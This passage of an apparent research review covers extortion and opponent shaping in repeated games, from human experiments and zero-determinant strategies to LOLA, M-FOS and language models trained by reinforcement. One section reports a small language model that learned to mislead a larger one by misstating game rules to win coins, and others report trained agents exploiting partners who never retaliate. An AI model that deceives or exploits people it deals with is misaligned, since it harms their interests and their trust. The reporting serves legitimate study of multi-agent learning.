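| Mild extortion | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 |

The difference grew during the game. With generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With extortioners, it rose from 30% to 40%, which was not a statistically significant change. A third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated in the last ten rounds. Slow learning of the best reply might explain part of the gap but not all of it, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the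 participants said afterward that equality had affected their decisions.

Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about €0.011 a round and cost the program about €0.029. Over the whole game, students in that group earned an average of €7.65, excluding the show-up fee. By Press and Dyson's formula, full cooperation would have earned them about €11.45. The program earned about €11.50, but could have earned €22.40 if students had always cooperated.

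People are more willing to give in to extortion if they know they are playing against a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), participants knew this and played for longer. They eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Because both conditions changed, it is hard to say how much each mattered. Still, giving in is reasonable if money is all that matters, since refusing to cooperate can't get better terms from a fixed program.

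Whether people succeed at extortion also depends on the circumstances. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort their partners but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), some players had the power to replace their partners. Those who used extortion earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who did not, while the extortioners' partners earned 16.1. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) reports that human extortioners earned less than generous players unless they received a bonus for outscoring their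 partners. The bonus also made extortioners much harder for their partners to discipline.

### Strategies that refuse to yield

If the extortioner is the one adjusting its strategy, a partner can counter the extortion by keeping its own strategy fixed. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) call a fixed strategy unbending if a higher extortion factor always lowers the extortioner's own payoff against it. An extortioner maximizing its payoff against such a strategy will lower its factor toward 1, where both players earn the same.

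Generous zero-determinant strategies are unbending. For example, a player can always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and cooperate with probability 0.5 after being exploited, 0.7 after exploiting its partner and 0.2 after mutual defection. If exploiting earns 4 points, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1 and being exploited 0, the player's average score always falls short of 3 by twice as much as its partner's. The table compares this player with one that gives in and always cooperates.

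| Extortion factor | Extortioner's payoff if the partner gives in | Extortioner's payoff against the generous player | Generous player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.18 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.29 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.40 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 3.58 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

At a factor of 3, the generous player gets 1.4 points a round by refusing, compared with 1.8 if it gives in. Refusing lowers its own score by 0.4 points a round and the extortioner's by 1.2. If the extortioner responds by becoming fair, both get 3, which is 1.2 more than the generous player would get by giving in. In a game of known length, the generous player scores more in total by refusing if the extortioner becomes fair before three-quarters of the rounds are over. If the extortioner never changes, the generous player ends up with less than if it had given in.

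An unbending player can still earn less than its opponent. Chen and Fu give the example of the Gambler, a strategy produced by an optimization algorithm. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 2, the Gambler gets 1.5 points a round and the extortioner gets 2. Against a constant cooperator, the extortioner would get 3.5 and the cooperator 2.25. In simulated populations of 100 players, where successful strategies spread, extortion almost disappeared under strong selection. In a population of two, extortion beats the Gambler because success there depends only on earning more than the other player.

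Q-learners often arrive at win-stay, lose-shift, which is unbending only when T + S < 2P. Payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 don't meet that condition. With these payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift gets 1.31 points a round against an extortioner with a factor of 3, while the extortioner gets 1.92, and the two never settle into mutual cooperation. An extortioner with a higher factor would get even more, so it has no reason to become fair against this strategy.

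When both players adapt, the outcome depends partly on how quickly each adapts. In Chen and Fu's simulations, even fast-learning partners could bring about fairness if they kept some of their unbending features. Chen and Fu acknowledge that, in practice, a player may not recognize extortion in time, since an extortioner looks much like an ordinary reciprocator with a slight bias. They also acknowledge that a player who does recognize it may stop resisting too soon, because giving in brings a higher payoff in the short run.

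### A learner that weighs fairness and total payoff

A naive learner can do even worse with another naive learner than with an extortioner. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues simulated pairs of naive learners in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022). Each learner's strategy depended on the previous round, and the learner repeatedly tested small random changes to it, keeping those that raised its own payoff. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, only about 6% of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection.

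The researchers then replaced one of the two with a learner that has a different goal. This learner sometimes accepts a change only if it raises the pair's total payoff, and sometimes only if it makes the two payoffs more equal. The probability of judging by the total is

exp(−(payoff difference)² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, as in these simulations, the learner always judges by the total when payoffs are equal. At a difference of 0.1 it does so 61% of the time, and at 0.3 only about 1% of the time. When one such learner played with a selfish one, most pairs ended up cooperating.

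If both players start by always defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the fair-minded learner looks for changes that raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff and raises its partner's. As the gap grows, the learner favors changes that reduce it, such as cooperating mainly after the partner has cooperated. Once its cooperation depends on the partner's, the selfish partner can earn more by cooperating too. The total rises, the payoffs stay close, and the process continues toward full cooperation. As with extortion, one player changes which behavior earns the other the most, but here the gains are shared equally.

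The learner needs to optimize both total payoff and equality. A learner that optimized only the total tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploited it. One that optimized only equality got equal but low payoffs. Combining equality with the learner's own payoff worked about as badly as pairing two selfish learners.

The fair-minded learner can also lead its partner to take turns. With payoffs of 9, 3, 0 and −1, alternating yields an average of 4 points each, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Two selfish learners usually failed to cooperate at all in this game, while pairs with one fair-minded learner usually learned to alternate.

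McAvoy and colleagues also used their rule to reexamine the strong extortion and strong generosity groups in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment. Under the rule, selfish learners should learn to cooperate with both programs, while fair-minded learners should cooperate fully only with the generous one. The students behaved more like the fair-minded learners. They cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortioner.

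The rule requires more information than ordinary reinforcement learning, because a learner must know something about its partner's payoffs to tell whether a change would raise the total or reduce the gap. The researchers also tuned σ separately for each game, although a single value of 0.25 gave similar results.

To find out which learning rule would spread, they simulated populations in which successful rules became more common. In the game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the selfish rule won if players had fewer than about 20 opportunities to revise their strategies, because fair-minded learners had not yet benefited from their early cooperation. With somewhat more opportunities, either rule could win, depending on which was more common at the start. With more than about 60, the fair-minded rule took over even if it started as a small minority. A selfish learner still earned at least as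 much as its fair-minded partner in every match, but selfish learners earned so little with each other that their rule died out.

Selfish learning can also survive in the long run in games where pairs of selfish learners already reach efficient outcomes. Two examples are the hero game, in which both players gain if they choose different actions but each wants the better role, and the version of Chicken in which taking turns pays more than both giving way. Selfish pairs often settle on an arrangement where the same player always gets the larger payoff. But their total payoff is already as high as it can be, and a learning rule spreads according to its average payoff, so a rule that divides the total more fairly has no advantage.

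## Agents that take their partner's learning into account

Press and Dyson worked out their extortion strategies with algebra. An agent can also learn to influence a partner that is itself learning, by choosing its actions or updates based on how they will affect what the partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the two sides end up cooperating.

### Looking one update ahead

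Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the approach with a method they called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their long-run rewards. A naive learner moves its policy in the direction that raises its own reward fastest:

new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁

Here δ is the step size, and ∂V₁/∂θ₁ is the change in V₁ per unit change in θ₁ if the partner's policy stays fixed. A LOLA agent instead considers what it will earn after its partner has taken one naive step of size η. This adds a term:

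new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂]

The last factor measures how the agent's policy changes the partner's next step, and the factor before it measures how much the agent gains from that step. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) calls the naive part of such updates the "direct term" and the added part the "shaping term".

A simplified version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why the shaping term favors reciprocity. Suppose the partner cooperates at a rate q. The agent cooperates with probability b after the partner defects and b + r after the partner cooperates, so r measures how strongly it reciprocates. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3, so the long-run averages are

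V₁ = 1 + 3q − (b + rq)

V₂ = 1 + 3(b + rq) − q.

A naive agent lowers both b and r because it treats q as fixed, so any cooperation seems only to reduce its own reward. The direct term is −1 for b and −q for r.

The partner's next naive step is η × (3r − 1), which depends on r but not on b. Unconditional cooperation gives the partner no reason to change, so it has no shaping term. Reciprocity has a shaping term of η × (3 − r) × 3. If q = 0.5, η = 0.2 and the agent does not yet reciprocate (r = 0), the direct term for r is −0.5 and the shaping term is 1.8, so the agent begins to reciprocate. Once r passes 1/3, the partner gains by cooperating more.

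If the pair reaches full cooperation with r = 1, the two terms add up to −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, and the agent keeps reciprocating. This result depends on how fast the agent assumes its partner learns. With η = 0.1, the terms would add up to −0.4 and reciprocity would start to erode.

### LOLA's results and faults

Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Unless noted otherwise, the prisoner's dilemma scores in the rest of this section add 3 to each payoff, giving 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each agent gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

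In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged a reward of 1.02 a round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with about 21% for the naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs still averaged 1.83. In a separate test, a LOLA agent earned 1.72 and its naive partner earned 1.46, so both did better than naive learners paired with each other.

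These results were striking in 2017, but the method has several weaknesses. A LOLA agent needs to know its partner's payoffs and policy parameters. In the Coins game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own color, compared with 50% for agents collecting coins at random. This fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to infer the partner's policy from its moves. The shaping term also contains second derivatives, which take a lot of computation and produce noisy estimates. And a LOLA agent looks only one update ahead, so it cannot plan to change its partner over a longer period.

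LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner. When both players use LOLA, this assumption is false, and each expects the other to give way. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes such agents as "arrogant" because they push hard in opposite directions. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of Chicken in which each player loses 100 points in a crash. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, while two naive learners averaged about 0.

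If each LOLA agent instead assumes that its partner also uses LOLA, that assumption is still wrong, because the partner it imagines assumes a naive learner. Correcting this takes another level of reasoning, and then another. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) showed that this sequence does not always converge, even in simple games. They instead trained a pair of update rules so that each would correctly account for the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents using these rules earned nearly the highest possible total reward, though they did not learn tit-for-tat. LOLA can also move players away from stable outcomes, and Willi and colleagues proved that consistent assumptions do not fix this.

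### Treating the partner's learning as the game

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, plans further ahead. It treats the partner's whole course of learning as a larger game:

1. The M-FOS agent chooses a policy for an entire repeated prisoner's dilemma.
2. The two agents play, and the M-FOS agent's reward for that game counts as one reward in the larger game.
3. The partner updates its policy using its own learning rule.
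4. The M-FOS agent looks at both policies and chooses its next one.

The agent maximizes its total reward over 100 games, so it can give up reward early if that leads the partner to act in ways that earn the agent more later. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this problem without a formula for how the partner learns.

| Partner | M-FOS agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 2.49 | 0.86 |
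| LOLA | 2.27 | 0.91 |
| Another M-FOS agent | 1.99 | 1.99 |

The naive learner and the LOLA agent both earned less than the 1 they could have guaranteed themselves by always defecting. No fixed extortion strategy can push a partner below that payoff if the partner finds its best reply. The M-FOS agent did so by exploiting how slowly its partners learned. It played roughly tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between extortion and outright defection. The learner adjusted in steps too small to keep up with these switches.

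Lu and colleagues then let the partner see each new M-FOS policy in advance and calculate the best reply. The M-FOS agent could no longer exploit the partner's delay, and it settled on a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion, earning 2.29.

M-FOS's result against LOLA is less robust than it looks in the table. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm and with PPO, and reported the better score. M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA when trained with the genetic algorithm, but with PPO both players ended near mutual cooperation.

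To get M-FOS agents to cooperate with each other, Lu and colleagues first trained them with naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. Most of the resulting policies resembled tit-for-tat. It was not obvious why practice at exploiting naive partners would produce a strategy like tit-for-tat.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues offered a three-step explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They call an agent learning-aware if it takes its partner's updates into account.

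**Naive learners give in to extortion.** Even a learning-aware agent that starts out always defecting learns to reward a naive learner's cooperation some of the time, because this teaches the naive learner to cooperate, which earns the agent more.

**Two extortioners push each other toward cooperation.** An extortioner's partner gains in the long run by cooperating, even if the partner is an extortioner too. If their strategies were fixed, both would end up defecting, but if both keep learning, each can raise its own reward by cooperating more.

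In simulations, groups that mixed naive learners with learning-aware agents learned to cooperate. Playing with naive learners gives an agent a reason to make its cooperation conditional, while playing with other learning-aware agents gives it a reason to offer less one-sided terms. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because no agent could observe a partner learning in response to its own behavior.

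In the mixed group, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because an agent that always defects would gain by rewarding the naive learners. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either. Agents that started with tit-for-tat shifted to slightly different policies that taught naive learners faster, though they still cooperated fully with each other.

Meulemans and colleagues used LOLA to test this account. A LOLA agent simulates naive updates to its partner's actual policy, and here the partner is another LOLA agent. After a few simulated updates, the imagined partner still resembles an extortioner, so both pressures are present. After many, it becomes an ordinary naive learner, and only the pressure to extort remains. As the account predicts, LOLA pairs cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked 20 ahead. When the researchers froze one of the 20-step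 policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the 20-step agents had not simply learned to defect.

These tests used exact gradients, which are available only in simple games. For other games, Meulemans and colleagues derived a learning rule that works from experience and corrects how earlier methods assign credit. Naive learners usually update after a batch of parallel games, so an action affects the reward in its own game immediately, but the update it contributes to affects every later game in the batch. With 16 parallel games, the M-FOS rule gives the current game 16 times too much weight relative to later ones.

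Meulemans and colleagues then trained neural networks with a memory spanning 20 short games. Three-quarters of their partners were naive learners, and nobody told the networks which kind of partner they had. With the corrected rule, learning-aware agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. With the M-FOS rule, the same networks ended up defecting.

### One agent in both roles

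In this account, naive learners update often, while learning-aware agents watch them over many games. Weis and colleagues asked whether a single kind of agent could fill both roles. Their agents remember every round of the current game, so they can adapt to a partner during the game without changing the network's weights (in-context learning). The weights change more slowly, through training on many games.

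Each game lasted 100 rounds. An agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a partner with a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had and had to work it out from the partner's moves. A known final round gives players a reason to defect, but Weis and colleagues judged 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave roughly as they would in an endless game.

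The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both training methods the researchers used. A2C, a standard method, adjusts the agent's policy directly from its rewards. The researchers' own method, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favor the actions with better predicted results.

When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed partners, the learning agents ended in mutual defection. The fixed partners did not teach cooperation by example, because a random strategy is as likely to reward defection as cooperation.

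Cooperation also collapsed when the researchers kept the variety of partners but told each agent at the start of a game which kind it faced, giving it either a fixed partner's five probabilities or a signal that the partner was another learner. This test is more informative than removing the fixed partners, which also changed the games used for the prediction-based agents' initial training. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to adapt to the partner's moves, so the partner has much less opportunity to influence it.

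Weis and colleagues then tested each link in the explanation separately, using the prediction-based agents:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify an unfamiliar strategy and move to the best reply within a single game.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, leading the frozen one to cooperate on unfair terms.
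3. They took two of these extortioners and trained them against each other. Each made the other more cooperative during a game, and training reinforced the change until both cooperated.

The full experiment showed some signs of the same process. Partway through training in the mixed population, agents began their games by trying to extort their partners, and cooperation between learners rose as the game went on. When the partner turned out to be a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate, the agents mostly defected.

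The ability to adapt during a game therefore makes an agent both exploitable and capable of cooperation. The frozen agent in step 2 could adjust its play but not its underlying policy, and it got the worse deal. In step 3, both agents could change their policies, and the unfair terms disappeared. A developer who stops training an agent before deploying it may leave it open to the same exploitation. But the frozen agent had never met another learner during training, and an agent from the mixed population might be harder to exploit.

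The evidence is weaker for A2C. An A2C agent earned more from extorting its frozen partner than the prediction-based extortioner did, about 2.25 a round compared with about 1.9. But its behavior was irregular, and it may have found a quirk in that partner. When two A2C extortioners trained together, they moved toward cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into defection.

Selfish learners can also start cooperating without anticipating each other's updates. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studied a population of naive gradient learners in which each agent played against all the others. They could reach cooperation if their learning rates varied, but it did not last. An isolated pair of such learners still ended in mutual defection.

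### One-sided shaping, fixed partners and larger games

If only one agent shapes, the effect on the other depends on how far ahead the shaper can plan. A naive learner did better with a LOLA agent than with another naive learner, but it earned less against an M-FOS agent than it would have from mutual defection. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a more lopsided result with language models. In that study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.1, while two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection for 1 point each.

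If the partner does not learn, the agent cannot shape its learning and should simply find the best reply to the partner's fixed strategy. A LOLA agent can fail to find it because it still tries to influence an update that the partner never makes. In the simplified model above with η = 0.2, a LOLA agent facing a constant cooperator would learn to reciprocate fully and earn 3 points a round, when it could earn 4 by defecting. Against a constant defector, the same mistake loses no points, because an agent that only reciprocates never cooperates with a defector. The agents of Weis and colleagues avoid the problem by learning about each partner from its moves.

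Shaping can work in games larger than the prisoner's dilemma, but it is harder to achieve. In Coins, an M-FOS agent that could see only past play scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 for two PPO learners. In CleanUp-lite, Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning, but the naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other shaping methods. These naive learners started as copies of the learning-aware agents because they would have learned the game too slowly from scratch. When learning-aware agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained by the other methods.

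Advantage Alignment, a more recent shaping method, also handles more than two agents and continuous actions, according to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026).

Many shaping methods need information about the partner that a real agent would rarely have. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network to serve as an agent's update rule. After each match, the network adjusts the agent's policy using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves the agent observed. The rule had the highest average score in a tournament covering the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, Coins and two other games, even though some of its competitors had access to their partners' policies or parameters.

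Lee and colleagues also trained the rule against partners built to exploit it, because training for high reward does not by itself protect it from them. When the rule trained against a copy of itself, they gave each player the pair's average reward. Its cooperation with copies is therefore not evidence that self-interest alone would have produced that cooperation.

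## Language models trained by reinforcement in dilemma and bargaining games

Most of the learners discussed so far started with random policies or arbitrary values, but a language model starts with habits learned from predicting a vast amount of human writing and, usually, from further training to be helpful and polite. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, asked whether those habits persist once training rewards a model only for its own score.

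### Cooperative habits

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes 100-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the early chat models Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person. GPT-4, from 2023, was harsher and defected for the rest of the game after its opponent defected once, much like the grim trigger strategy.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five open models with people. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated almost all the time, Llama cooperated more than people in most rounds, and Phi cooperated least. People cooperated more with a fixed partner, as the theory of repeated games suggests, but the models cooperated slightly less. The models' cooperation therefore seems to reflect a general tendency to cooperate more than the effect of expected future rounds.

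Some newer models' cooperation depends more on how the partner plays. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. The difference was smaller for the students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, who cooperated 67.7% of the time with generous partners and 34.2% with extortionate ones.

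Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. He then simulated populations of 12 players in which successful types spread. When the three types were equally common at the start, the cooperative type won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. But when two-thirds of the players began as aggressive and 10% of moves went wrong, aggressive players took over in 52% to 77% of runs. They would have taken over in 67% by chance alone, so the cooperative strategies had lost most of their advantage.

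Showing a model more of the game's history can also make it cooperate less. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, cooperated 91% of the time in one dilemma when it could see the last two rounds, but only 2% of the time when it could see the last 80. In another dilemma, the same model always cooperated, whether it saw one past round or 80.

### Three games

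Piche and colleagues used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They called the moves A and B and left out the game's name, because the game was probably in the models' training data.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, and the values change every round. Both players see all the values, then claim a number of each item. If they claim more than ten of one kind, they split that kind in proportion to their claims. Suppose hats are worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, books are the reverse, and balls are worth 1 to both. If both claim everything, each gets half of everything, for 60 points. If Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books and they halve the balls, each gets 105.

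Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation:

1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each of ten coins is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. A player with rock knows only that the partner has paper or scissors.
2. Each player sends the other one message, which can say anything.
3. Both players simultaneously propose how many coins to keep, and the sharing rule from Split No-Comm applies.
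4. The game reveals both hands and both proposals, so any lie about a hand comes out before the next round.

The best joint plan is to be honest and give every coin to the winning hand. A player then gets 100 points in some rounds and 0 in others, for an average of 50. This amounts to taking turns in a random order.

The table shows the average payoffs for two simple kinds of player. A cooperator claims whatever is worth more to it than to its partner, and half of anything they value equally. A defector claims everything.

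| Game | Defecting on a cooperator (T) | Both cooperate (R) | Both defect (P) | Cooperating with a defector (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 141.7 | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 52.5 | 50 | 27.5 | 25 |

Defecting gains an agent very little in Trust-and-Split: 5 points in a round when it has the losing hand and nothing when it has the winning one. In an endless game against grim trigger, cooperating would earn more than defecting at any discount factor above about 0.18, compared with 0.33 in Split No-Comm and 0.5 in this prisoner's dilemma. Piche and colleagues trained with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.96, so discounting of future rewards can't explain what their models learned. The fixed length of the games probably can't either, since the researchers found no difference when they made the length random.

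### Ordinary training makes the models greedy

The researchers adapted GRPO, a common method for training language models. A model plays several games against itself with the same sequence of hands or item values. For each round, the advantage is the reward the model went on to earn minus the average from the other games. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely. Each player counts only its own reward, which makes it a naive learner.

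Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and all became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model initially earned more than the mutual-defection payoff, then gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly learned to earn more before collapsing into greedy play, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight to it.

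In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins. Checking only their messages for lies would not have revealed the problem.

Rewarding each agent for the pair's total score stopped the agents from being greedy but left them defenseless against greedy opponents. Two agents trained this way earned 49.9 points each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. Against agents that ordinary training had made greedy, they earned 17.5 points and their opponents earned 50.6. Even the simple cooperator in the table would have earned 25, because it would claim every coin when it had the winning hand.

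### A small model learns to mislead a larger one

A greedy agent can do more damage to a partner that never adapts. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the small model began to earn more at the larger one's expense, and the gap kept growing.

Sometimes it did this by misstating the rules. When it had scissors and its partner had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, although the rules of rock-paper-scissors were enough to show that the claim was false. In the example the researchers examined, it had reasoned about the arithmetic but had not considered that its partner might be deceiving it.

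The same training also worked against GPT-5 nano, another 2025 model run at low reasoning effort. The small model began exploiting it after about 150 steps, though the researchers could afford only one run. In both cases, the small model received points for coins, not for lying, but false claims helped it get coins. The experiments do not show whether either partner would have caught the lie with more reasoning.

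### Advantage Alignment

LOLA can teach small networks to reciprocate, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs less computation. The method assumes that the partner tries to maximize its own reward and tends to choose actions that it expects to be well rewarded. Such a partner will repeat a move that earned a high reward, so the agent should respond in ways that raise the partner's reward for helpful moves and lower it for harmful ones.

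Ordinary training weights the agent's move in round t by its advantage, Aₜ. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

weight = Aₜ + β × γ × Bₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

- Bₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round, which shows whether the partner did better or worse than average after the move.
- The sum in brackets is the agent's own recent record, with older rounds counting for less.
- β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount factor.

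The sign of the added term depends on both the partner's advantage and the agent's record:

| | Move is good for the partner | Move is bad for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has lately done well** | Encourages the move | Discourages it |
| **Agent has lately done badly** | Discourages the move | Encourages it |

Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, and that cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +2 for its partner. Ordinary training would make cooperating less likely. If the agent had an advantage of +1 in the previous round and 0 before that, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.81. The total weight is then +0.31, so training makes cooperating more likely. If the previous advantage was −1, the added term is −0.81 and the total is −1.31, so training discourages cooperating more strongly than ordinary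 training would.

Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's update contains a term of the same kind, and that this term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium. It therefore won't disturb a pair that has reached a good equilibrium. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term won't move a pair that has completely settled there. A language model's cooperative habits might help by starting it away from mutual defection. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* describes how an agent with several partners sums one such term for each.

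Piche and colleagues had to choose β carefully because the agents became greedy if it was too small. If it was too large, the agents could increase the added term by doing badly themselves, since a poor record and a loss for the partner are both negative and their product is positive. The researchers also saved earlier versions of each agent and used them as partners in half of the training games.

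### How the trained agents played

The researchers used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B eight times on each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. They cooperated with copies of themselves and with constant cooperators, and lost only the opening round to constant defectors. The table shows average points per round in the other two games, with the trained agent first.

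| Partner | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| A cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| A defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

The trained agents earned almost as much against defectors as another defector would have. In one Trust-and-Split game, an agent retaliated after its partner claimed too much, then cooperated again once its partner did.

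When the researchers told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained the rule, the model followed it in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the two splitting games.

To see which parts of the method mattered, Piche and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained each version three times. These are the average points that agents earned with copies of themselves:

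| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games that share hands or values | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the added term, every run became greedy. Old partners mattered most in Split No-Comm, and comparing games with the same random events mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where the luck of the hands would otherwise hide the effect of the agent's choices.

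The researchers then repeated the test that GPT-OSS-120B had failed. They froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new, selfish learners against them in Trust-and-Split. The learners couldn't exploit the agents and ended up cooperating because it earned them more. Lerer and Peysakhovich had found the same result with amTFT in the Coins game, but they had built its reciprocity by hand.

### Where the method falls short

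Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. The averages above include them and so understate the scores of the successful runs. If the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5 when playing copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. In the failed runs, the probabilities used for generating text stopped matching those used for training, and the agents increasingly ignored the required format. This looks more like an engineering fault than a flaw in the underlying idea, but anyone deploying the method would still have to detect it.

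The method also failed to transfer to another model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, and its output became malformed in all three runs. They didn't try other settings.

Successful agents still took advantage of partners who never retaliated. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 while an unconditional cooperator earned 37.1, although honest sharing would have given both about 50. The method rewards generosity only as a way of influencing the partner, so agents have no reason to be generous to a partner who will cooperate anyway. A person who trusted such an agent could therefore get a worse deal than one who monitored it.

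The agent needs its partner's advantages only during training. These depend on the partner's rewards, which a company has when it trains an agent in self-play but would not normally have for another company's agent.

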